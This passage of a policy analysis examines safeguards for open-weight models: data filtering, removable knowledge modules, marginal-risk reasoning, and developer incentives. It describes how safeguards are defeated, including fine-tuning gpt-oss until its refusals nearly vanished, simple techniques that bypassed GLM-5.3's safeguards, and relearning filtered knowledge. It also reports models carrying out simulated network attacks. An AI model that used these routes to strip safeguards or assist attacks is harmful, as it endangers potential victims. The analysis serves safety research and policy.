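| Weak filter | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the mid-training data removed by the weak filter with scientific documents that the classifier had approved, which may have helped. The gains on LAMBADA are probably not real. The study reports the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another, so a gap of a few points means little. In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues write that they now think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

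A loss confined to biology would barely change the score on a test of general knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues also divided MMLU's 57 topics into groups. One group contains the 53 topics unrelated to biology, and another contains high-school and college biology. They describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor, but claim "no apparent net degradation" only for abilities outside biology.

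O'Brien and colleagues left the remaining two topics, virology and medical genomics, out of both groups because they overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. This is a sensible way to check whether a filter spares what it should. But legitimate virologists work on these subjects, so the study does not measure how much less useful the filter made the model to them.

One WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any student of gene therapy has to learn. When a filter lowers the WMDP-Bio score from 43% to about 35%, part of the apparent success is the loss of useful knowledge like this. A virologist would probably lose more if a commercial model were filtered, because it would otherwise have learned more virology.

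Anthropic's 2025 study looked more closely at the neighbouring sciences. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. The filter they settled on removed about a third of the model's above-chance score on WMDP. They found no significant drop on biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, on MMLU as a whole, or on tests of code, prose and mathematics. When they made the filter more aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary biology and chemistry. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

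This shows that a mild filter does little damage to useful abilities. It is weaker evidence about a strict filter, because most of the knowledge that WMDP tests survived. The check on biology and chemistry may also understate the loss. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers using Claude's answers to MMLU biology and chemistry questions as the harmless documents, which favoured classifiers that spare this sort of material. Journal articles on viral vaccines would have been a harder test.

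Shilov and colleagues measured how much the subjects next to biology suffer. They used small models trained on Wikipedia and translated each result into lost computing:

penalty = 1 − (compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally well / compute actually used)

A filter that removed only the biology articles carried a penalty of 95% on biology and 7% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A stricter filter that also removed the articles on those neighbouring subjects raised the penalty on them to 67%, but the penalty on biology only to 96%. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge, because the total amount of training stayed the same and more of it went to other topics. The experiment used one small model trained on an encyclopaedia, so it doesn't settle how filtering works at scale, but the result is an argument for narrow filters.

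A narrow filter can still remove useful abilities while barely reducing the dangerous one it was meant to remove. Maiwald and colleagues found that protein models trained without viral proteins did almost as well as unfiltered models on all other proteins, which suggests that some biological knowledge can sometimes be removed with little effect on the rest. But the effect on viral proteins was very uneven. The researchers tested how well their largest model predicted the effects of mutations, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect ranking. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were best at modelling retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A developer who used this filter to make pandemic flu harder to engineer would mostly have hindered work on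 HIV.

More precise filters should reduce the damage. Rathi and Radford found that removing single tokens suppressed an unwanted subject as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. For a general assistant, the measured side effects of filtering biology are small and likely to shrink. The objection is much stronger for virologists, because the filter is meant to remove knowledge they need for their work.

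### Hacking and cyber defence

Offence and defence overlap more in computer security than in biology. To repair a flaw, an engineer has to find it and understand how an intruder would use it, and the most convincing proof that a flaw matters is a program that exploits it. Companies pay testers to attack their own networks. These testers have permission and criminals don't, but that permission does not appear in the code or in most of the text a filter would read.

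Both depend on the ability to read and write software, which is also one of the main things people want from a language model. Virology is a small part of what a general assistant does, so a developer can remove it without most customers noticing. Losing some coding skill would lower the scores that developers advertise. Moonshot, for example, advertised Kimi K2.5's skill at finding known vulnerabilities.

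Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities, such as hacking, that are closely intertwined with useful ones. They add that the effects of filtering out narrow scientific topics have not lasted, while those of filtering out whole fields have. A developer who therefore filtered out all of computer security would also remove the knowledge that defenders use.

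There is little direct evidence on whether offensive and defensive security abilities can be separated. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they isolated, using about 40 million tokens of research papers, but left ordinary program code in the main training data. Their results show that a model can learn academic writing about security separately from everything else, but offensive and defensive papers went into the same module. They also measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, not whether it could still find and exploit a bug. They list entangled abilities first among the limits of their method and accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method.

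A developer might do better by filtering training tasks instead of documents, leaving out those that reward a working attack and keeping those that reward a correct repair. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model competitive on coding, which suggests that the skills can be partly separated. No filtering experiment described so far has compared how well models trained with and without filtering defend a network, so how much filtering would hurt defenders is still a guess. The fear of losing useful abilities is more reasonable for hacking than for the other subjects developers worry about.

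### Adapting a safeguarded model

Whether a safeguard hinders harmless customisation depends mostly on how it works. TAR can degrade the model for customers whose data resembles the forget set. Methods that make a model destroy its own abilities under harmful fine-tuning carry a similar risk, since they could mistake a legitimate user's fine-tuning for harmful fine-tuning and ruin the whole model.

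Filtering leaves some text out of a model's training data but does not make the model resist further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio merely because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, and the results also bear on this point. They fine-tuned an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, with hazardous biology removed, and the two models changed in much the same way. LAMBADA scores rose by 9.7 points for the unfiltered model and 7.6 for the filtered one, MMLU scores fell by 2.1 and 3.2 points, and scores on the other two general tests moved by less than a point. The filtered model apparently took in new material about as well as the unfiltered one.

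Customers who need the removed knowledge can also restore it. An infectious-disease institute could fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers, as an attacker would, at the same price. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins would cost between $47 and $79. Fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

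Two common objections to filtering are that attackers can easily undo it and that it takes useful abilities away from legitimate specialists. These objections conflict, because specialists lose little if they can easily undo the filter too. A method such as DETER, which made medical knowledge up to 20 times harder to relearn than ordinary filtering did, would also make that knowledge harder for a hospital to restore. A developer can still hold both objections if the specialists lack the staff for fine-tuning and the attackers don't, which is plausible for a small clinic and unlikely for a pharmaceutical company.

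Relearning is an imperfect fix, however. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up with unfiltered ones after 300 million tokens of retraining. If an institute publishes its retrained model, everyone else also gets access to the knowledge that the filter removed.

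Some users can avoid retraining by giving the model documents to read. The filtered models performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Attackers can exploit this too, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could use it to give only trusted customers access to a library of dual-use papers. A laboratory running an open model could connect its own library. This would help more with looking up facts than with judgement that depends on knowing a whole field.

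### Keeping the knowledge in parts that can be deleted

A more ambitious answer is to train one model with the hazardous knowledge and then remove that knowledge from the copy released to the public. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this. Training normally adjusts weights throughout the network in response to each piece of text. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments so that text on a chosen subject changes only one region. Deleting that region afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked even when they had labelled only part of the relevant data.

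Shilov and colleagues refine this approach by reserving some neurons and attention heads for the hazardous subject. In each layer of their model trained on Wikipedia, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They switched these parts off when training on text known to be about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them, and trained the whole network on unlabelled text as usual.

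Most of the text was unlabelled, and some of it inevitably contained biology. The reserved parts absorb most of what a model learns from such text, but some leaks into the rest. Shilov and colleagues measured this leak in a smaller model, using Spanish in place of hazardous knowledge. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved parts, it retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

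On the Wikipedia model, deletion removed biology more thoroughly than either filter did, with a penalty of 99%. Restoring the knowledge took roughly 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about as much as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. But the public version lost more useful knowledge than a model trained with the narrow filter. Its penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science was 38%, compared with 7% for the narrow filter, and it did slightly worse on general knowledge, where the filtered model improved. The main advantage of localising knowledge this way is that the developer also gets a second model.

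Before deletion, the version with the best public results had a penalty of 85% on biology, so a trusted biologist would have received a model with little knowledge of biology. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared parts. This lowered the full model's penalty on biology to 30%, and its performance on other subjects was almost as good as an ordinary model's. After deletion the penalty on biology was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. The developer thus has to accept some biology knowledge in the public model to keep more of it in the private one.

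Roland and colleagues come closer to having both. They tested their method of removable modules, GRAM, in a model with 800 million parameters, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With any one module switched on, the model did about as well as one trained on the general data plus that subject. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering the data took five runs. The modules also worked in combination, so four of them allow 16 versions, and a developer could give a vaccine laboratory a version with the virology module but not the cybersecurity one.

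With poor labels, the method removed more knowledge than filtering did but still left a lot in place. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the model with its modules deleted did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model with 60% of the training compute, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering. Neither result would be reassuring for weapons knowledge, and a developer with labels that poor would have to improve them before relying on either method.

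This research is still some way from a commercial release. Shilov and colleagues call their small experiments a proof of concept, and Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Both groups measured how well their models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation, and they expect some developers would rather avoid the extra complexity in their training software.

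Many of the largest open models use a different design, called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Shilov and colleagues did not test this design. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to such models by adding a training stage that writes hazardous knowledge into designated experts, which the developer can then remove. Meanwhile, the remaining experts train on general text with the designated ones blocked, so that the hazardous knowledge they already hold decays. This could let a developer avoid a new pretraining run. However, the parts of the network that all tokens share stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain.

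Even if hazardous-knowledge removal worked perfectly, it would give specialists only part of what they want from open weights. Trusted users would probably reach the full model through the developer's servers, which wouldn't help a laboratory that chose an open model to keep its data on its own machines. The developer could instead send the full weights to vetted institutions, but if one of them leaked its copy, the removal would no longer protect anyone.

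## The view that the added risk is too small

A developer might see no point in filtering even after accepting that it works, costs little and barely harms the model. If people can already get the same help with a weapon or a cyberattack from other models, textbooks or a search engine, removing it from one more model changes very little. On this view, the relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

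### The argument from marginal risk

The standard early statement of this view is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), by 25 researchers at universities, companies and non-profits. They ask how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search, and criticize earlier work for often skipping this comparison. For example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues also suspect that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack.

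They propose six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused harm. One of the 25, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, later co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*.

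The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, highlights it as a key takeaway of a related policy brief. OpenAI relied on it a year later.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about whether to release models, but the reasoning carries over to safeguards. Let R₀ be the risk if a developer releases nothing, R₁ the risk if it releases an unprotected model, and Rₛ the risk if it releases the model with a safeguard. Then

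value of the safeguard = R₁ − Rₛ ≤ R₁ − R₀ = marginal risk

as long as the protected release does not itself make the world safer than no release. Even a perfect safeguard can't prevent more harm than the release would have added. An attacker can also choose among all the models online, so a model that is worse at hacking or virology than an existing open one adds almost nothing, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run. This is a good reason not to filter a small research model such as Llada-8B. It is a weaker reason for the developer of the most capable open model, whose release does extend what people can download.

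### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made the fullest public use of this argument when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it had also reused filters from its earlier GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the models' pretraining text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

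OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not train the model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

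For biology they also trained the model to search the web and gave it a mix of specialist tasks, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. They had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into published laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because this was the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. The table compares the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the High level, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

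| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
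| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols from experts' own work | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in any of these comparisons, so their worst case was probably closer to that of gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

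To improve the model's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. This barely helped. The model still scored below o3 and, without hints, failed every attempt to attack a small simulated network. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and stopping too early, not from a lack of security knowledge.

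OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either subject, even after this training. On the second question, the company found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell during OpenAI's assessment only because two other companies released their models before it. Initially, its main open rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison, and they were good enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance.

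### A filter that seemed to make no difference

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether the filtering had worked. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as good as gpt-oss on general tests, but its biology data had not been cut in the same way, so they expected it to know more biology. After training o4-mini to stop refusing, they found that the two models did about equally well on biology. They concluded that halving the biology data "did not have a substantial effect". Casper and colleagues cite this result as an example of ineffective filtering.

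OpenAI's comparison is weak evidence about stricter filters. OpenAI kept about half of the biology data it downsampled, whereas O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document their word list flagged. Halving the data on a subject should set a model back by a factor of about two, compared with the factor of 30 that Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering, and tests like these could easily miss an effect that small. OpenAI also reused its weapons filters from GPT-4o. If o4-mini's data went through them too, the comparison measured only the effect of the halving.

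The two models may also have differed in other ways, since OpenAI did not train an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues offer the more hopeful reading that an attacker may gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology. They did not test this, and they say that putting the filtered documents back might have made their attack stronger.

The marginal-risk argument did not stop OpenAI from filtering, but it let the company release the model even though the filter seemed to have had no effect. The other nine developers in Casper and colleagues' review published no tampering tests. Any that thought their release added little risk made that judgment without the kind of evidence OpenAI collected.

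### Kimi K3 and the shrinking gap

OpenAI's conclusion depended on the state of open models in mid-2025. Other open models were about as good as gpt-oss, and all of them were below High, the level that OpenAI considered dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected open models to reach that level, and warned that even small ones might do so if progress continued.

The best evidence from 2026 concerns hacking. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 and published the results four days before the weights were due. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model was well behind the best American models but ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for hacking.

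One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

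The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the model its initial access. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own under those conditions. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was also the first open model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one.

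Defenders of the marginal-risk argument could cite these results, because Kimi K3 was only somewhat better than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and much worse than closed models that anyone could pay to use. But the comparison with closed models is misleading, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account cannot simply use the abilities that the test measured. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Compared with the closed models as the public can use them, K3 therefore adds more risk than the test results suggest.

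The Decoder suggests a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so that output would contain few examples of them. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards kept some attack examples out of K3's training data. This explanation is speculative, and others could account for the scores.

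The lag between open and closed models matters to this argument because it gives defenders time to prepare. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking specifically. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level in hacking with a closed one from February, and about six months behind in general ability.

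Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model with no new capabilities can still add risk if it lets an attacker make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

### The warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, and thought the added risk was large enough to act on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the delay a temporary guardrail, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their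 strongest models for this work.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a warning Anthropic published on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first AI able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and had given it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and anyone could download it. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

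Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the warning as part of a wider dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. But others without that interest reached a similar view of the model's hacking ability. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

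Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks the alarm is overdone. In a reply of 6 October, summarised in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), he argues that the case for banning open models is weakened because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out. In an earlier essay, summarised by 4o4-ai, he objected that an attacker needs computing power and good tools as well as the weights to reproduce what a model can do.

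The lack of known attacks is some evidence that such a release does not lead to immediate disaster. It is weak evidence about the longer run, because five weeks is a short time and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used, especially if it ran on a private machine. Lambert's point about computing is stronger, but it applies less to well-funded criminal groups, and the cost of running models keeps falling.

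GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on the reasoning in Kapoor and colleagues' example. They judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Defenders did get Mythos Preview first, but their head start was about four months, and in the same year models went from failing every multi-stage scenario to solving some of them.

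None of this transfers directly to biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The marginal-risk argument is probably still stronger for factual knowledge about viruses. Several open models already answer about four in five WMDP questions correctly, and nobody can withdraw them, so removing the same facts from another model of similar ability would achieve little. Removal could matter more for a much more capable model, which might combine those facts into a plan that the older models could not produce.

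### When small additions add up

Each developer who uses the argument compares its model with the best one already available. Once the model is out, it becomes part of the comparison for the next developer. If Rₙ is the total risk after the nth release, then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Many releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. Suppose a developer worries only about releases that raise the best open-weight score on a dangerous task by more than five points. Ten successive releases that each raise it by three points would all pass, but together they would raise it by 30.

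Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They caution developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if no single release is a clear jump. The ExploitBench scores from the summer of 2026 show how quickly this can happen. The GLM-5.3 score is Z.ai's own, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), and Z.ai may have run the test differently than the two governments did.

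| Open model | Announced | ExploitBench score | Gain on the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4% | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% | 7.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | 22.2 points |

Moonshot could fairly have called Kimi K3's gain of 7.8 points modest, but Z.ai could not have said the same of GLM-5.3, which scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3. In two months, the best open score rose by 30 points, from about a third of what the leading American models had scored in July to about 70%. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 leaves out about a quarter of that rise.

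Developers can address this objection by keeping the point of comparison fixed. Kapoor and colleagues allow marginal risk to be measured against hypothetical baselines as well as the present situation. A developer could compare its model with the open models of a year earlier, or with the same model offered only through its own servers. It could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High level, and stop comparing once a model crosses it.

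Even with a fixed baseline, though, filtering may not be worthwhile for a single developer. If Moonshot had removed all hacking skill from Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 would have remained the best open model for hacking until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about a month later. Defenders would have gained a month, which might not seem worth it to a company that had to give up part of its model's coding ability. They would have gained much more if Z.ai had done the same. The value of any one safeguard depends heavily on coordination among developers, which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot supply. Moonshot nevertheless cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for almost two months and the marginal-risk argument for leaving the data in was stronger than in July.

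## The view that developers have no reason to use them

A company might not use a safeguard even if it worked well, cost little and preserved the model's useful abilities, because the company would be paying to benefit other people. Casper and colleagues write that private companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for leading open-weight models are "currently limited".

A hazard filter protects the possible victims of an attack. They are strangers to the developer, don't know that they would be the victims, and have no way to pay the developer to remove hazardous knowledge, while customers pay for what a model can do. A company that sells access to a closed model has a little more at stake, because an attacker would be its own customer and would leave records on its servers. After an open release, the developer may never learn that its model was used in an attack.

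Many open-weight developers also have little money to spare. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), describes China's AI industry as weakly profitable because publishing open models is largely a bet on future revenue. Such a company can't easily justify paying for a feature that no customer will pay for.

Weak incentives may also have held back the research. Casper and colleagues note that any safeguard for an open model can withstand only limited tampering, so researchers who work on one take a large risk for a limited reward. The methods may therefore be unready partly because few companies have tried hard to develop them. The fullest study of filtering came from a non-profit group and a government institute. Anthropic has also published filtering experiments, but it sells closed models.

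### A payoff example

Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models, and each can either keep hazardous knowledge in its model or remove it. A developer that removes it loses 2 units, in money and model abilities. If both remove it, each gains 5 units, because a disaster that would turn governments and customers against all open models becomes less likely. If only one removes it, attackers download the other model and neither developer gains the 5 units. These numbers are invented for illustration.

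| | B keeps the knowledge | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the knowledge** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets −2 |
| **A removes it** | A gets −2, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both developers do best if both remove the knowledge, but A should do so only if it expects B to. If q is the probability that B removes the knowledge, then

A's expected gain from removal = 5q − 2

which is positive only when q is above 40%. The condition gets harder to meet with more rivals, because attackers need only one unfiltered model. If A has nine rivals and believes that each is 90% likely to remove the knowledge, independently of the others, the chance that all nine do so is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A would keep the knowledge even though it thinks well of every one of its rivals.

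In this version, a developer that trusted the others to remove the knowledge would willingly remove it too. That changes if the only developer to keep the knowledge wins customers from the rest. Suppose those customers give A 4 units if it keeps what B removed, compared with 3 if it removes the knowledge too. A then does better by keeping the knowledge whatever B does, and a promise between them to remove it would not hold. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The first version probably fits virology, which few customers would miss. Hacking is closer to the second, since security companies and some programmers might move to the model that still had the skill.

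A penalty would solve the problem in both versions. If every developer that published the knowledge lost 3 units, removal would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But the penalty has to apply to all the rivals. If it applies only to A, A removes the knowledge, loses 2 units and protects nobody.

Some of the example's assumptions are often false. Competing models are rarely equal, and when the strongest open model lacks a skill, attackers have to use a weaker model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was far ahead of other open models on ExploitBench, so Z.ai could have protected people by acting alone, at least until another developer caught up.

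The example also leaves out the models that are already online, which nobody can withdraw. Because of them, the gain of 5 units would start close to zero and grow only as new models became able to do things with hazardous knowledge that old ones can't. A developer would have to accept the drawbacks of safeguards now for a benefit that would come later, if at all.

Two other simplifications make removal look worse than it is. Developers publish several models a year, so a developer that removes the knowledge from one can see what its rivals do and respond in the next. A developer may also lose much less than 2 units by removing the knowledge. If A lost half a unit, it would need only a 10% chance that its rivals would join in.

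The most doubtful number is the 5, the developer's own share of a benefit that goes mostly to other people. If that share is smaller than the cost of removing the knowledge, no developer will remove it, even if it is certain that all the others will. Whether developers have a reason to act therefore depends on what outsiders add to the payoffs.

### What buyers want

Developers build safety products when customers have a use for them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released separate screening models to accompany their open-weight models. A bank that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model can use one to block dangerous answers, and can adjust it to the bank's own rules. The bank then has little reason to care whether the underlying model contains any knowledge of virology.

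Some users want fewer restrictions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Most people who download them are probably tired of refusals and have no interest in weapons. They aren't asking for filtering, though it would bother them less than refusal training does because it doesn't add lectures to a model's answers.

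Filtering could be a selling point because no trick prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned, and a customer's own fine-tuning is unlikely to introduce it. A company running a public service might value both properties, but only if it knew about them and believed the developer's account of what had been removed.

Sales have not depended on these methods so far. Open models compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on price, customisation and letting customers run them on their own machines, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). BOFIT cites a Chinese official's figures that daily use of Chinese models rose from about 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to about 140 trillion in March 2026. In that period, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba wrote little or nothing about filtering data for safety.

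### Reputation and the risk of reporting a safeguard

A safeguard can improve a developer's reputation only if people notice it. Refusal training is easy to notice because a journalist can ask a new model for bomb-making instructions and publish the answer the same day, so a company that skips it risks embarrassment. People don't notice missing knowledge in the same way, or resistance to fine-tuning, which most users never try. This difference helps explain why developers routinely use refusal training but not circuit breaking.

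Industry norms don't make up for this. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open-weight models. Developers have not agreed on what a report should contain, so a company can publish nothing without breaking a rule or hurting its reputation. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of OpenAI testing gpt-oss by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have judged their models safe, but the public has to trust that judgment.

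Reporting a safeguard also exposes a developer to criticism if others can defeat it. OpenAI published the result that made its gpt-oss filter look ineffective, and other researchers now cite that filter as a failure. DeepSeek did not mention any filter for R1, so nobody could say that one had failed. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safety controls, and Anthropic then publicised how easily simple techniques got past them.

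Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, because a developer could easily claim more than it has done. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", which means making a product look safer than it is, and add that without common tampering tests, developers might adopt superficial safeguards that only look good in an evaluation. The suspicion also falls on honest developers, who get no extra credit for a thorough filter if customers and journalists can't tell it from a token one.

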